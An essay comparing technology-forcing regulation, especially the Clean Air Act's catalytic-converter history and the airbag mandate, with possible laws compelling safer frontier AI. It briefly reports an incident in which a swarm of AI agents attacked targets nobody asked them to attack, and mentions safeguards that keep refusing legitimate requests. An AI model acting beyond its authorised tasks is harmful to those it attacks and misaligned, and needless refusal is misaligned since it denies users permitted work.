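# Technology-forcing regulation and safety mandates as precedents for compelling safer AI

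## What technology-forcing law is and what it would ask of AI developers

Technology-forcing regulation requires a result that no product on the market can yet deliver and gives industry a deadline for achieving it. The best-known example is the United States Clean Air Act of 1970, which set exhaust limits that no car in production at the time could meet. Governments have used this kind of law, and milder versions of it, to get airbags into cars and remove ozone-destroying chemicals from spray cans. These cases can help us judge whether AI companies would voluntarily adopt a safer way of building AI if it was slower or more expensive, and whether a law could make them adopt it if they would not.

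The question matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, places these models at the top of a wider class of "foundation models", which take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and then serve as the base for many applications. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models have since overtaken both. A law about frontier AI therefore has to define which models it covers by some measure, such as computing cost or number of users, and somebody has to keep that measure current.

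### Why firms undersupply safety

Markets can reward safe products, because buyers who can recognize them will pay more, and a maker that hurts its customers loses their trust and may lose in court. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why these pressures are weaker in AI than in most industries. Hardly any buyer can judge how dangerous a complex model is, and its developers have trouble too, because nobody can test every input or fully explain what a neural network does. Much of the harm also falls on people other than the buyer. When a court buys biased software to help decide who waits for trial in jail, for example, its errors harm the defendants. And a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to consider a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed that.

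Competition makes this worse. Safety work uses staff, computing power and time that could go toward an earlier release. If releasing first is more profitable than releasing second, a company that cuts its testing gains ground, and rivals who see or merely expect this cut theirs too. They all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Every firm would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to lose by taking care alone. They note that the argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which AI may not have, since latecomers can copy. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this is true. They point out that drug companies also gain a lot from speed but don't keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. They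 think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum level of safety for all drug companies.

The history of cars partly supports the pessimistic view that safety doesn't sell. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge (Arbel, 2026, *Catalytic Regulation*). Yet Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let competitors use the design, and built one of the industry's best-known brands on safety, so the view doesn't always hold. Users can't, however, inspect most of what makes an AI model safe the way a car buyer can inspect a seat belt.

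Evidence from AI companies is limited and mixed. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the researcher Jan Leike recalls that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were adopted more widely. Leike adds that the products differed in other respects, so this is only a correlation. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then but, according to Arbel, left the team with 1% to 2%.

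In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the AI company he runs, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whether or not its rivals did the same. He believes in a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company attracts recruits and customers and so shames the others into copying it. But he also asked governments to require the other frontier companies to match the commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and outlines legislation. Both proposals suggest he does not think setting an example is enough.

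A firm may even want a law to bind it, provided the law also binds everyone else. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a formal model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI and sets its initial safety and performance, and specialist companies then adapt it for particular uses. When the regulator sets suitable standards for both kinds of company, regulation acts as a commitment, and safety and performance are both higher than they would be without regulation. Weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make the product less safe than having no rules at all. The result is theoretical and assumes the regulator can find the right standard, but it shows that a mandate need not conflict with an industry's interests.

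### Following, forcing and codifying

A government that wants safer products can wait for the technology before requiring it. Such a technology-following rule takes effect only after someone has shown that a device works at reasonable cost. California began this way with smog. In 1960 its Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board resolved to set criteria for exhaust devices and then test devices against them. According to *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009), the state considered factors including purchase price, durability and the manufacturer's finances. California required nothing of carmakers until two devices had passed, because it did not want to give the first inventor a monopoly.

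California's rule gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their own work, because they had no obligation until two devices had been certified. In March 1964 they told the state that they could not meet its standard before 1967. Three months later the board certified four devices, all from outside companies, and fitting became compulsory for 1966. (*Exhaust-purifiers to be Compulsory in California*, in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, named the chemical firm W. R. Grace among the applicants.) By August the carmakers had announced their own engine modifications for the 1966 models. They used none of the four devices, and many of the independent developers gave up on the field. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to suppress competition in pollution controls, and the parties settled that year.

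Miller and Solomon regard this as the failure that led California and then Congress to adopt a different method. That is a little harsh, since the state did get cleaner cars a year earlier than the industry had said was possible. But it lost the outside inventors, whose work had triggered the rule and who sold nothing as a result.

A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that firms cannot meet with technology in production when the government makes the rule. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, writes that in the 1970 Act Congress set limits no existing technology could satisfy and left firms to develop or license technology that would. Firms cannot delay such a requirement by hiding a working device, because the deadline is already fixed. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court, in a case about a power company, described the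 Act's three-year deadline as central to its scheme of "technology forcing". It held that the federal regulator could not reject a state's clean-air plan on the grounds that compliance looked infeasible, although the Act let companies raise infeasibility at other points.

The target in a technology-forcing law is hard to set. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that regulators need to know the technology and also judge how much an industry can invent. If regulators misjudge this, firms may spend heavily on something unnecessary or miss the target anyway.

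A codifying mandate can look like technology-forcing, but it does much less because it requires equipment that much of the industry already installs or plans to install. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, argue that the American car-safety regulator, which Congress created in 1966 to force technology, has worked mostly in this way since about 2000. An earlier and smaller example is California's requirement for devices to control crankcase fumes, which began with the 1964 models. Most carmakers were already fitting the devices to new California cars by 1961, according to Ate Up With Motor's *A Summary of Early U.S. Emissions Standards*. The effect of such a rule is the difference between actual adoption and counterfactual adoption, meaning how far the technology would have spread without the rule. Mashaw and Harfst say that this sort of regulation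 has an "illusory quality" to the extent that the equipment was coming anyway.

Any of these rules can take the form of a performance standard or a design standard. A performance standard sets a measured result and leaves the means to the firm. The 1970 Act's target for hydrocarbons, for example, came to 0.41 grams per mile, and carmakers could meet it however they liked. A design standard names the device, as federal law did when it required seat belts in new passenger cars. Scribner (2017), in *Toward Performance Based Transportation Safety Regulation*, objects to design standards because they shut out other methods, even those that would work better for less money. Lee and colleagues allow that naming the device can make sense where buyers know much less than makers, though a rule that relies on off-the-shelf equipment gives firms little reason to improve on it. The two forms can also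 be similar in practice, since a regulator who derives the number from one prototype has more or less chosen the device. A performance standard also needs a test, and nobody has one for a model's trustworthiness equivalent to the meter that measures exhaust.

### What a law could compel in AI

A legislature could require developers to put safeguards on a finished model, such as filters that block requests for help with a biological weapon. It could require them to monitor the model in use, to detect when it attacks a computer system or a customer misuses it. It could require changes to how the model is trained. Or it could demand a different kind of system altogether, such as one whose internal reasoning people can reliably inspect. Each of these requirements would interfere more with the developer's business than the one before, much as changing the engine would have interfered more with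 a carmaker's business in 1964 than adding a device to the exhaust pipe. Amodei's outline for legislation mostly proposes risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Rules like these compel checking and delay but leave open which safety technology the company uses.

Some of the technology exists. Developers already filter requests, and for years they have trained models on human judgments, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. A law requiring these things would follow or codify existing practice. Other technology is still missing. Leike warned that training on human judgments stops working once models take on tasks whose results people struggle to evaluate, and the tools for going further were then still under development. Arbel wrote in April 2026 that there is not yet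 a "three-point seat belt for AI". Later that year, Amodei cited as one reason to slow down an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He also reported milder incidents across the industry, including at his own company. A law meant to bring about the missing methods would be technology-forcing in the strict sense, and a rule that spread equipment carmakers already had available is not a useful precedent for it.

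### The alignment tax

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The alignment tax is the extra money, computing power or time that a safer system needs compared with a less safe one, plus any capability it loses. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, a developer loses nothing by aligning the system and may as well do it. If the tax is at its maximum, an aligned system is useless, so the developer can only choose between an unaligned system and none.

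Leike distinguishes lost performance, development expense and the time needed to get a model ready for release, and suggests measuring lost performance in computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computation to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that has to write every answer twice, so that the developer can keep the better one, has a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike puts this at 40%, which counts all four attempts instead of the three extra ones.) He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. Delay can matter just as much. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* judges that training advanced systems to hold human values would be competitive on cost and performance, but would probably arrive later than other approaches.

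The tax can also be negative. When OpenAI researchers first trained a language model at scale on human judgments, they reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this did more to make it helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls such a case an "alignment subsidy" and leaves open whether training models to respect the law would be one. Where developers benefit from making models safer, a mandate would mainly affect stragglers. Otherwise, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees two ways forward: finding actors willing to pay the tax, or reducing it. A law could help with both, because it would make rivals pay the tax at the same time and create a market for cheaper ways to comply.

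### Rival readings of the record

People who know these precedents draw different lessons from them. Miller and Solomon argue that firm requirements get industry to build what it had called impossible, and the catalytic converter is the usual evidence. The history of airbags suggests that forcing fails when the regulator can postpone or withdraw its own demand. Some conclude from ozone-depleting chemicals that a ban succeeds only when a substitute is already within reach. Mashaw and Harfst's history supports the view that mandates mostly complete changes industry has already begun. Others would rely instead on insurers and on product liability, the legal duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm from a defective product. Some also suspect that mandates serve the firms that already own the required technology. That suspicion is somewhat stronger for AI because, as Karpf (2026) observes in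 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company now asking for rules is also the one winning the race.

These readings differ on four questions when applied to frontier AI. The first is how much safety would cost, since a law is hardly needed to secure cheap improvements, and few laws survive the resistance that ruinously expensive ones provoke. The second is whether a regulator can define safer AI and test for it. The third is whether a requirement would take effect in time, given how quickly the models change, and the fourth is whether development would move to countries that did not impose it.

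## The case that a firm deadline forces invention: catalytic converters

Supporters of technology-forcing law rely above all on the catalytic converter, a canister in a car's exhaust pipe that turns most of the pollution into less harmful gases. No mass-produced car had one in 1970. Five years later most new cars sold in the United States did, and by the early 1980s a better version also removed a pollutant that the first type did not. Carmakers had told the regulator, the courts and Congress that they could not do this in the time available.

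### Why Congress set limits that nobody could meet

Few drivers will pay extra for a cleaner car, because they would still breathe everyone else's exhaust. Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, conceded this in 1970 and concluded that government had to shape the market, as Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. Without a mandate, the argument goes, a company that expects no sales from cleaner exhaust has little reason to invent the technology for it.

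Congress therefore fixed both the result and the date. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, lawmakers knew that the technology did not yet exist and that the schedule was ambitious, but most thought nothing else would get the industry to develop it. MECA is the trade association of companies that make emission controls, so this account suits its members. Electoral politics also made the limits stricter. *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation* (Tao, Garnsey and colleagues, 2009) describes a bidding war between President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie. Muskie's first bill, in 1969, required only what existing technology could achieve. Nixon responded with a tighter target for 1975 and a 90% cut as a research goal for 1980, and Muskie then moved the 90% cut forward to 1975.

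The resulting Act limited cars of the 1975 model year to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, a tenth of the 1970 limits. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 3.1 grams per mile in 1975 and 0.4 in 1976. Each type of car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The lead time, from the making of the rule to the date firms had to comply, was about three and a half years. According to Tao and colleagues, developing a new car normally takes between two and a half and seven years, even with technology the maker already understands.

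The Act also had a suspension clause, which let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits for one year only. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces its terms. The EPA head had to find that the delay was essential to the public interest and that the company had made every good-faith effort to meet the limits. The company also had to show that the technology would not be available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences must not have indicated otherwise. Any longer delay required a new Act of Congress.

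The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave think that provisions like this decide whether forcing works. *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) argues that a demanding standard doesn't guarantee results by itself, and that much depends on credible enforcement, competition between firms and uncertainty about the technology. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) extends the argument through a comparison with airbags, where the regulator could postpone its own rule. Lee and colleagues object that this argument overlooks the technology itself, since one device may be harder to build than another whatever the regulator's powers.

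Competition mattered because the carmakers' best hope was that none of them would meet the standard. In that case, Tao and colleagues point out, the government could hardly close down the American car industry and might exempt everyone. A single company with a working car, or a supplier with a working converter, could prevent such an exemption.

### How a converter cleans exhaust

Exhaust contains hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide because some of the fuel burns incompletely. A catalyst helps them finish burning on the way out. In an oxidation converter, the hot gas flows over a thin layer of platinum, often with palladium, on ceramic pellets or the walls of a ceramic honeycomb. Carbon monoxide combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide (2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂), and hydrocarbons become carbon dioxide and water.

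Nitrogen oxides need the opposite treatment. They form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in the heat of the engine, and the catalyst has to separate them again. Rhodium does this well, with carbon monoxide in the exhaust taking up the oxygen (2CO + 2NO → 2CO₂ + N₂). A three-way converter, which contains both rhodium and platinum, can treat all three pollutants at once, but only if the engine takes in about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air than that, the nitrogen oxides pass through untreated. With more fuel, too little oxygen remains to deal with the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. Engineers solved this by placing an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connecting it to a small computer that keeps correcting the mixture.

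Leaded gasoline ruins both kinds of converter by disabling the catalyst. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the U.S. Department of Transportation, quotes industry researchers who thought in 1957 that developing a catalyst that could tolerate lead would be more practical than taking lead out of gasoline. In 1974, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, the EPA instead introduced rules requiring unleaded gasoline in new cars with converters. So the limits on cars worked only because a second rule changed the fuel, which carmakers did not sell.

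### What the regulator could find out

To apply the suspension clause, the EPA had to know what the industry was capable of, and it had good reason to distrust what the industry told it. A Justice Department memorandum, which the Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted, describes how carmakers had handled smog research since the 1950s. They shared patents, announced solutions only through their trade association and installed devices on a common date. An internal Ford document records that the company was preparing exhaust controls for its 1966 models while the industry was telling California to expect them in 1967, and recommends that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". (This is a prosecutor's account. The companies settled the resulting lawsuit without a trial and without admitting anything.)

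The settlement, a consent decree of October 1969, broke up the arrangement. It barred the big carmakers from exchanging unpublished technical information about emission controls and from filing joint statements with a regulator, without its written permission, about whether they could meet a standard by a given date. Both bans were to last ten years. The companies could still discuss basic research and testing methods.

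Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the decree created an "information vacuum". Each company kept its research to itself, so nobody knew how far the technology had advanced, and the EPA had to find out through its own hearings and technical assessments between 1972 and 1975. It used subpoenas as well as requests, and its files came to include the minutes of Chrysler's internal committee on emissions policy.

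The decree probably helped the EPA as much as it hindered it. Under the old arrangement, the industry might have given the agency a single statement that the limits were impossible. Now each company had to describe its own progress, and their answers differed.

### Five years of argument over what was possible

In the spring of 1972, Volvo applied for a suspension of the 1975 limits, followed by Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester. They said that no technology for meeting the limits was ready for mass production. Engelhard, a precious-metals company that was developing a converter with Ford, its customer, disagreed. Its converter had stayed within the limits for 25,000 miles on the road, and it saw no reason why the device should not last the full 50,000. Ford replied that Engelhard had used a special lead-free gasoline and an ash-free oil, which made the catalyst last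 longer but would not be on sale in 1975.

Another supplier, the British company Johnson Matthey, also presented test results to the EPA. Tao and colleagues write that the company, working with the engineering firm Ricardo, had already met the 1975 limits, which they consider pivotal. Their account relies heavily on interviews with Gary Acres, who led Johnson Matthey's catalyst research, and Dexter credits Engelhard with the leading role. Neither company had settled the matter by May 12, 1972, when William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the suspension. He acknowledged that no manufacturer had yet run a car for 50,000 miles within the limits, but he was betting that promising technology could meet them in the time that remained.

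Later that year Engelhard completed the 50,000 miles. Ford, which had by then contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters for 1975 to 1977 from Engelhard, repeated its objections and added that the test had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. Chrysler dropped Engelhard for a competitor. Engelhard's officials testified that this was punishment for contradicting Chrysler in public, while Chrysler said its reasons were economic. A supplier that publicly contradicts its customers evidently risks losing their business, even when a regulator is on its side.

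The American applicants sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the case back to the EPA. The court considered wrongly refusing a delay more dangerous than wrongly granting one, because a refusal might halt production and eliminate jobs. It therefore wanted high confidence in any prediction that companies could comply. This reversed the logic of the clause, which had put the burden of proof on the applicants.

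EPA staff reanalyzed the test data engine by engine. They adjusted the results of cars that lacked the best available parts or had run on the wrong fuel, then ran a quarter of a million simulated calculations to allow for variation between cars and between tests. They concluded with 95% confidence that General Motors could meet the original 1975 limits on at least 93% of its sales. Ford could do so on 55%, American Motors and International Harvester on 26%, and Chrysler on none. The industry total was 66%, which Ruckelshaus thought was too low to meet the demand for new cars.

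Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay in April 1973, but gave production as his decisive reason. Manufacturers would have had to fit about ten million cars with a part that nobody had mass-produced. Even two suppliers warned of trouble on the assembly lines, and he gave their evidence weight because a delay would cost them money. He therefore set different interim limits for California, which had about a tenth of national sales. The limits there were strict enough to require converters on every new car, while most models elsewhere could pass without one. General Motors and Ford had proposed starting in California. The relaxed limits applied to Chrysler too, although Ruckelshaus had questioned whether it had made a good-faith effort. If the test is whether the whole industry can comply, the company that has done least may help win a delay for everyone.

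Ford and Chrysler went further and asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. Honda had already weakened their case. In December 1972 the EPA had certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. The engine burned a rich mixture at the top of the cylinder and a lean one below, which left less unburned fuel and carbon monoxide. Ford and Chrysler had both bought licenses to make it.

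The other was General Motors, which now told Congress that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to pay for themselves. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. This mattered to General Motors because its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American maker's. It had also spent about $215 million on converters, by one estimate, and needed to recover the money. The year before, it had asked for a suspension, but once it had invested, a freeze would have helped its less prepared rivals.

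In 1974 Congress left the interim limits in place and moved the original 1975 limits to 1977. General Motors put oxidation converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75%, Ford on 70% and American Motors on a third.

In early 1975, Russell Train, by then the head of the EPA, postponed the limits again, this time by a year because some people feared that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulfates. The danger never materialized. Jongmin Lee's *Engineering the Environment* (2013) traces a debate inside the agency about how far the government was responsible for the side effects of a device it had promoted.

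Nitrogen oxides remained the hardest problem. Universal Oil Products, a catalyst maker, had proposed a three-way converter in 1973, but as late as 1975 a vice president of General Motors called the idea "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California published tests of a Volvo with an Engelhard catalyst and an oxygen sensor and fuel injection from the German company Bosch. After an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear, it emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile. The car met every limit in the 1970 Act and used less fuel than Volvo's dirtier models. Volvo, which in 1972 had been the first company to ask for a suspension, had now shown that the limits could be met. According to Dexter, the company changed course because Swedish labor costs and a rising currency were making its cars expensive in America, and it hoped to hold its market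 share with better technology.

American carmakers were furious, partly because Congress was then considering postponing the limits to 1985. Some of their criticisms were sound. The sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, the catalyst used more rhodium than mines could supply if the whole industry adopted it, and nobody had shown that the system worked on the larger engines common in American cars. But these were problems of scale and cost, and engineers solved most of them over the next few years.

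The 1977 amendments fell between what California wanted and what the industry wanted. They moved the deadline for the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and, according to Lee and colleagues, the deadline for the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. They also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0, starting in 1981.

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
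| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act, for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 1970 Act, for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Volvo test, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| 1977 amendments, final limits | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

By the start of 1978, General Motors had decided to put three-way converters on all its American cars starting in 1981. Most new American cars had them by 1982.

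### Did the rules produce more invention?

Cleaner cars do not by themselves prove that the law increased invention, because companies could have met the limits by buying existing technology. To look for evidence of invention, Lee and colleagues searched American patents by keyword and technical class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones. They found 2,108 successful applications by companies for emission-control technology between 1968 and 1998. They then used a regression for count data to relate the number of these patents to the previous year's estimated spending on emission equipment, which they used as a proxy for the strictness of the rules. The regression also included the number of automotive patents of all kinds and a separate effect for each year.

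The spending measure had no statistically significant relationship with emission-control patents, so the paper's case for the law rests on the year effects. These were positive and significant in the 1970s and 1990s, when limits were tightening, but not in the 1980s, when federal limits did not change. They peaked in 1976 or 1977 and again in 1992 or 1993, shortly before stricter limits took effect, which is consistent with an industry that designs its cars years ahead. In a version that covers only American companies and controls for foreign patenting, the effects were positive from 1970 to 1974, which suggests the Act at first stimulated American firms more than their foreign competitors.

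This is moderate evidence. A year effect includes anything unusual about that year, such as oil prices or the arrival of cheap electronics. Lee and colleagues attribute the missing effect of spending to the quiet 1980s diluting the average, which is plausible but hard to check. Patents also measure attempts better than successes. But patenting rose with the rules in two decades when fuel prices and electronics were very different, and it is hard to think of another cause that fits both.

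### Three objections

The first limits took effect five or six years late, and the original nitrogen oxide limit did not take effect in this period. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* lists unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement held up in the courts among the failures of the 1970 Act. Supporters of forcing can reply that every postponement came with an interim limit. The interim limits for 1975 cut permitted hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by about half from 1974, and they led manufacturers to put converters on most new cars in the year Congress had originally chosen. A missed deadline can therefore still push firms to act, but the delays weaken one popular version of the story. The industry did not cut all three pollutants by 90% across its whole range in under four years, and the EPA's own figures suggest that Chrysler could not have done it for any two of them.

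The Act forced invention, though companies started from chemistry that people already understood. Industry researchers had called oxidation catalysts the most promising approach in 1957, and three of the four devices that California certified in 1964 were catalytic. It is therefore partly right to object that the law merely got companies to install existing technology. But the 1964 devices had to meet much looser limits, and in the spring of 1972 still no manufacturer had a car that could stay within the new limits for 50,000 miles. The three-way system needed a new catalyst, a durable sensor and electronic control. Dexter dates serious work on it to the early 1970s, when companies could see that the new limits would require a major innovation.

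The third objection is that the rules may have held back other ways of cutting emissions. Chrysler was developing a "lean-burn" engine, which used electronic spark control to burn a mixture of 18 parts air to one part fuel. It saved fuel and, without a converter, emitted little carbon monoxide or unburned fuel. But it could not meet the nitrogen oxide limits planned for 1977, and a three-way converter does not work with so much air. Chrysler postponed the engine's launch from the fall of 1975 to January 1976 and cut the first year's production from 200,000 cars to 65,000. Some industry observers blamed the regulations more than technical trouble. In the years that Dexter covers, neither lean-burn nor Honda's engine spread beyond its inventor's own cars.

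The Act set performance standards, but in practice the EPA favored catalytic converters. Ruckelshaus said openly that he had tightened California's 1975 carbon monoxide limit to make sure carmakers used catalysts there. This gave the industry experience with converters, but also gave converters a head start over other technologies. Dexter asks whether they had crowded out technologies that might eventually have been better, and says only time will tell.

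Chrysler wanted the nitrogen oxide limit held at 3.1 grams, as President Ford had proposed, and said that a freeze could create new opportunities for lean-burn. A freeze might have led to a cheaper and more economical engine, but it would also have allowed 18 times as much nitrogen oxide as the Volvo emitted in 1976. Regulators who wanted clean air soon had good reason to back the converter, though nobody knows how lean-burn would have developed with another ten years of work.

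### The conditions behind the result

The carmakers could not wait for this rule to go away. The EPA could give them only one extra year, and after that they had to persuade Congress in public. Congress granted delays more than once, but the strict limits stayed in the law and an interim limit applied in the meantime. A company that stopped work after winning a delay would have been unprepared for the next deadline.

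Outsiders also stood to make money by proving the industry wrong. Dexter notes that the catalyst companies had no other car products to risk and a large market to gain. He thinks the limits might well have been much weaker if foreign carmakers hadn't shown that three-way converters were practical. Frontier AI may lack an outside supplier like the catalyst maker Engelhard. Much of the research on making these models safe takes place inside the companies that a law would bind, and an outside firm with a better method would need access to a frontier model to prove it worked.

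Congress asked for something that engineers could measure and that chemists knew to be possible in principle. Some carmakers later cheated on exhaust tests, but in 1972 Engelhard and Ford at least had a common measure, and they argued about how long a catalyst would last and how fast factories could make it. The unsolved parts of AI safety are at an earlier stage, since researchers still disagree about which methods would work on more capable models and how to tell whether they had worked. A law that set a deadline for solving them would require more than the 1970 Act did.

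## The case that forcing fails when a rule can be undone: airbags

The year before Congress set its exhaust limits, the Department of Transportation proposed requiring the same carmakers to protect people who did not wear seat belts. It had airbags in mind and wanted them by January 1972. The law did not require airbags in every new car and light truck until September 1998. In between, officials issued the requirement, postponed it, suspended it, revived it, repealed it and brought it back. In the Supreme Court's opinion on the repeal, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, Justice White (1983) counted about 60 rulemaking notices up to that point.

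People who think forcing is fragile like this comparison because the same companies objected to both rules in much the same words and at nearly the same time. The cases differed in who controlled the deadline. Congress wrote the exhaust limits and their dates into the Clean Air Act. The safety Act of 1966 only told the department to issue standards that were practicable, met the need for safety and were stated in objective terms. The department chose the numbers, dates and tests itself, so it could also change them.

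The fullest history is Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005). Albaum had been an officer of a car insurer that campaigned for airbags, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, supported the study. He doesn't claim to be neutral, though he gives the carmakers' evidence at length.

### A device that needed no cooperation

The department's first rule, Standard 208 of 1967, required seat belts, but few people wore them. Douglas Toms, who ran the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put belt use in 1970 at 20 to 30% for lap belts and about 4% for shoulder belts. Persuasion didn't help much. IIHS showed belt advertisements to half of 13,000 cable television subscribers and found no significant difference in belt use between the two halves. After the government required a buzzer and a warning light, 18% of drivers in cars with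 them wore belts, compared with 16% in cars without them.

NHTSA therefore wanted "passive restraints", which protect people who do nothing. An airbag has to detect a crash within about 20 milliseconds and fill within about 40, before the occupant reaches the dashboard. It spreads the force over much more of the body than a belt does. The agency estimated in 1969, from limited test data, that a 200-pound man would suffer minor to moderate injuries at 40 times the force of gravity in a lap and shoulder belt, and the same injuries at 80 times with an airbag.

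Nobody was selling such a device. The parts maker Eaton had been developing one with Ford. In 1968 Eaton hoped to have it ready in three or four years, but a Ford spokesman thought ten was more likely. When a Ford engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag outside a public meeting in August 1969, it didn't inflate. General Motors was more hopeful. Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts, and in June 1970 the company proposed to build 150,000 cars with airbags in the 1973 model year, have capacity for a million the year after, and make airbags standard in all its 1975 cars.

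The November 1970 rule required cars to protect test dummies in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier, in front seats by July 1973 and in rear seats by July 1974. A companion proposal added side crashes and rollovers, although carmakers had no established way to meet the side-crash test. This was technology-forcing in the strict sense, and the largest carmaker had volunteered to meet the front-seat requirement just a year or so later than the government wanted.

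### How the deadline moved

On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Ford's president, Lee Iacocca, complained to President Nixon in the Oval Office about the cost of pollution and safety rules. Nixon said he would see what he could do about airbags. His aide John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to order the Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, "to make sure that they didn't go into effect". Volpe protested in writing, without success. White House staff then negotiated with the carmakers, and in October NHTSA proposed postponing the airbag requirement to August 1975. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader suspected what had happened and sued for the documents, but a court refused to release them.

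The airbag episode is the best evidence that forcing fails when a rule can easily be undone. The head of the EPA had to hold hearings, publish findings and defend them in court to give carmakers one extra year to meet exhaust standards, whereas Nixon delayed the airbag requirement by two years with a private instruction.

The carmakers, except General Motors, had also sued. In December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist, and that choosing airbags over belts was within its discretion. But by two votes to one it found that the crash test was not objective. The dummy's neck was too stiff, and nobody had specified how to build its head, so repeated tests of the same car might give different results. The dissenting judge thought a measurable result was enough, and would have let carmakers refine the measurements as they developed the technology.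 NHTSA did not appeal. In August 1973 it adopted a better dummy, which General Motors had helped to develop. By then, General Motors said, it was too late to equip the 100,000 cars it had planned for 1974. It halved that number and cut its plan for 1975 from a million cars to 100,000.

In the meantime, carmakers could comply with an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most chose it for their 1974 models. IIHS observed 44% of city drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts in cars with the interlock, against 8% in cars with only the buzzer and light. But drivers hated it, and many owners had it disconnected. Newspapers ran stories of people stranded by faulty systems. The House voted 339 to 49 to ban the requirement, and Congress banned it in October 1974, about a year after the first cars with interlocks went on sale. Congress also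 gave itself 60 days to veto any future rule that required more than seat belts.

Congress can undo a safety rule as easily as an agency can, if the rule irritates enough voters. Drivers did not notice the catalytic converter, but an AI safeguard that keeps refusing legitimate requests would be more like the interlock, and might be removed despite evidence that it worked.

General Motors offered airbags as an option in some 1974 Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles, and sold about 10,000 by 1976. Lee and colleagues call this remarkably low, since buyers who chose the airbag avoided the interlock. The reason for the low sales is less clear. In a 1971 study for General Motors, about half of 630 recent car buyers preferred airbags, even after hearing the price, but the company did not publish the result for years. Chrysler published a survey of 270 couples in which 3% preferred airbags, but it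 had first given them a list with many disadvantages for airbags and few for belts. People often don't buy what they say they would, so the General Motors survey doesn't prove that the demand existed. But General Motors was asking the government to postpone the rule, so it had little reason to promote the option heavily.

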